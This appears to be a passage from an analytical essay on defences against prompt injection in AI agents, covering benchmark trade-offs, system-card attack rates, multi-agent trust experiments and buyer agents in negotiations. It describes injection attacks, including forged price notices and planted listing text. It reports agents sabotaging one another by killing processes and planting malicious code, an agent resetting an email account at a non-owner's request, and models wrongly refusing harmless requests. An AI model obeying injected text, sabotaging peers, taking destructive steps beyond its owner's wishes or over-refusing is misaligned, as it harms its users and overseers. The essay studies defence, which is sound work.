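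Agents are usually reported to complete 77% of AgentDojo tasks with CaMeL and 84% without it, a loss of one completed task in twelve. Ma and colleagues found CaMeL the most effective defence overall, but with much larger losses. It lowered benign performance more than any other defence on four of their five models, so on those four, agents using it must have completed at least a quarter fewer tasks than undefended agents. The larger losses may be partly because most of the models were small or fast versions. Writing a correct plan for files the model hasn't seen is harder than working through them step by step, and a weak model will probably make more mistakes.

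Some tasks can't be fully planned in advance, even with a perfect model. If a user says "do everything on my to-do list", nobody can write the program before reading the list. If the list includes a flight booking, the software can't determine whether the user or an attacker added it. Blocking the booking is safe but leaves the task unfinished, and allowing it makes injections possible again.

Ma and colleagues measured how much this kind of delegation matters. They sorted tasks by how much the user leaves to outside content:

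- The request gives the action and all its details, as in changing an address to one that the user supplies.
- The request gives the action, but the agent has to read a detail such as an amount from a file.
- The request leaves the action itself to the file, as with the to-do list.

With PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, the adaptive attack succeeded in 17% of the fully specified tasks and 54% of those that left the action open. An attacker who can add an item to a to-do list doesn't need to write anything that looks like an injection. Attack success stayed at or below 11% in every group with Progent, DRIFT and ROPE, which tracks where data comes from and was developed by several of the same researchers. For many of the open-ended tasks, Progent and DRIFT prevent attacks by giving the agent read-only access, which also stops it from carrying out a legitimate to-do list.

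### Attack rates in the newest models

Developers now build much of this resistance into their models and publish attack success rates in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new releases. The rates depend heavily on what the agent is doing. The technology site VentureBeat reported the results for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attack attempts failed. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, attackers succeeded in 78.6% of cases without extra safeguards and 57.1% with them.

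If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, an attacker would be almost certain to succeed within 40 tries. But in 21% of cases attackers still failed after 200 tries, which suggests that the model resists some attacks very reliably and others hardly at all. These weak cases can't be seen in an average over single attempts.

Later Claude models did better. According to The Decoder, another technology site, no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. The true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, at 95% confidence, and this limit applies only to attacks like the ones in the test. On a test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, down from 5.5% with Opus 4.8.

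Anthropic describes Claude Mythos 5.1, the predecessor of the current Mythos 5.2, as its most robust model at the time on an external injection benchmark. The model also beat Mythos 5 on most tests of ability and rarely refused harmless requests about sensitive subjects. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 seldom failed against attacks made directly through the chat, but failed more often against those that came through tools and outside content.

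The evidence on wrongful refusals is mixed. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests better than GPT-5.6 Sol and also refuses fewer harmless ones. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 resisted injections better than Sonnet 4.6 but wrongly refused more coding requests related to cybersecurity. These are refusals of requests from the model's own user, so they are weak evidence of how often an agent rejects legitimate content from outside sources. The same is true of the 5.1 points that paddo noted Fable 5.1 lost to its safeguards.

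Newer models resist injections better and do more work, with no clear sign of a trade-off between the two. But none of these figures compares the same model before and after injection training, so that training could have reduced performance by anywhere from nothing to several points, with other improvements masking any loss. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that an absence of observed failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings, and the same caution applies to a score of zero in 129.

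### A liar and a lone expert

An agent that works with other agents can't distrust everything they send, because it needs their information. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes one experiment that penalised believing too much and another that penalised believing too little.

In the first, a listening agent makes ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, about a world it can't observe. Four scripted scouts each report part of the truth, and one of them lies at a fixed rate. Their reports overlap, so the liar will eventually contradict an honest scout, but nobody warns the listener that a scout might lie. At higher lying rates, the accuracy of Anthropic's Sonnet models fell to about 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%.

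The second experiment puts four agents in a group that must choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts all four share favour the wrong option, but individual agents hold other facts that should settle the choice in favour of the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85% of 400 episodes. Groups running on the other models chose correctly 17–36% of the time, worse than tossing a coin. A single agent with all the facts almost always chose correctly, so the groups failed because their members didn't share or believe the deciding facts.

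Anthropic concludes that no single level of trust can prevent agents both from believing false reports and from dismissing true ones. If a developer told every agent to believe a report only after a second source confirmed it, the rule would protect agents from a scout that lies. But it would also make the group dismiss the only member who knows something decisive, because nobody else could confirm it.

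The argument is sound, but the experiments don't test it, because Anthropic compared different models instead of varying how suspicious a single model was. Mythos 5 was among the best in the first experiment and far ahead in the second, which suggests that better judgement reduces both errors. Rerunning both experiments with a sentence in the prompt warning that some sources may lie would show whether the first score rises while the second falls. Scepticism also doesn't explain all of the second failure, since part of it came from agents not sharing the deciding fact they held.

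Another of Anthropic's experiments shows more directly that unfounded suspicion can lead agents to sabotage each other. Three copies of the same model each had to rewrite one program in a different language, and none knew about the others at first. Every model tested quickly assumed that the others were obstructing it on purpose, although each was following an honest instruction. The agents killed each other's processes, disabled accounts and planted malicious code disguised as a rival's work. Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98% of their 120 runs, but most conflicts between Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 agents ended by force or never ended.

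Anthropic suggests that agents need something like the institutions people rely on, such as reputations and courts, which catch both misplaced trust and misplaced doubt. The details call for caution, because reputation scores and a court in Ng and Shen's barter market left honest traders with less than they had under no rules.

### When the agent has to listen

Defences against injection work best when the agent can treat everything from outside as information, never as instructions. A buyer in the $4–$8 sale can't quite do that, because the seller's messages are supposed to change what it does. Even honest messages contain many requests, such as confirming by noon or choosing a delivery date, so a filter that removes text resembling an instruction would remove much of the negotiation. Filters already had the worst trade-off between robustness and performance among the defences that Ma and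 colleagues tested, and they would probably do even more harm here.

Separating trusted from untrusted sources carries over better to bargaining, if the developer decides which sources to trust for each value separately. ROPE lets a sensitive value, such as a payment amount, through only if it traces back to the user. Applied literally to bargaining, that rule would block every purchase at a price the seller named. A workable version would accept any price from the seller up to the principal's $8 limit, take the account number from the marketplace's records, and accept a change to the limit only through a channel that the seller can't write to. The forged $12 notice would then fail, and the agent would lose almost no honest deals.

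The channel an agent uses for confirmation matters because a careful agent can still ask the wrong person. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes two weeks in February 2026 during which twenty researchers tried to break agents that had real email accounts. One researcher, who wasn't the agent's owner, asked it to keep a secret and then to delete the email containing it. The agent had no tool for deleting emails, so it proposed resetting the whole email account. It double-checked with the researcher who wanted the deletion, then went ahead and cut off its own access to its email. The experiment gives no failure rates, but it shows why a buyer agent can't rely on a seller's confirmation to check that same seller.

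An agent that scores well on prompt injection tests may still accept claims of authorisation that it can't verify. Mythos 5.1 was Anthropic's most robust model on the external benchmark, but Anthropic found that it accepted these claims somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did. A seller who writes "your manager has already agreed to this" is making this kind of claim, and the message contains no planted instruction for the model to recognise.

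None of these designs stops plain lies about the goods or the market. Debenedetti and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a hotel recommendation when one hotel's listing contains text that makes the model always choose that hotel. The agent calls only the tools it should and returns the kind of answer the user wanted, so isolating the tools doesn't help. The seller's story about another buyer coming at noon would get through for the same reason.

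A principal can reduce the danger by giving the agent narrower instructions. "Buy this coffee grinder for at most $8" lets the seller influence only the price, while "sort out whatever the supplier needs" also lets the supplier influence what the agent does. But an agent following the narrow instruction has to turn down an honest seller who offers two grinders for $9, even if the principal would have wanted both.
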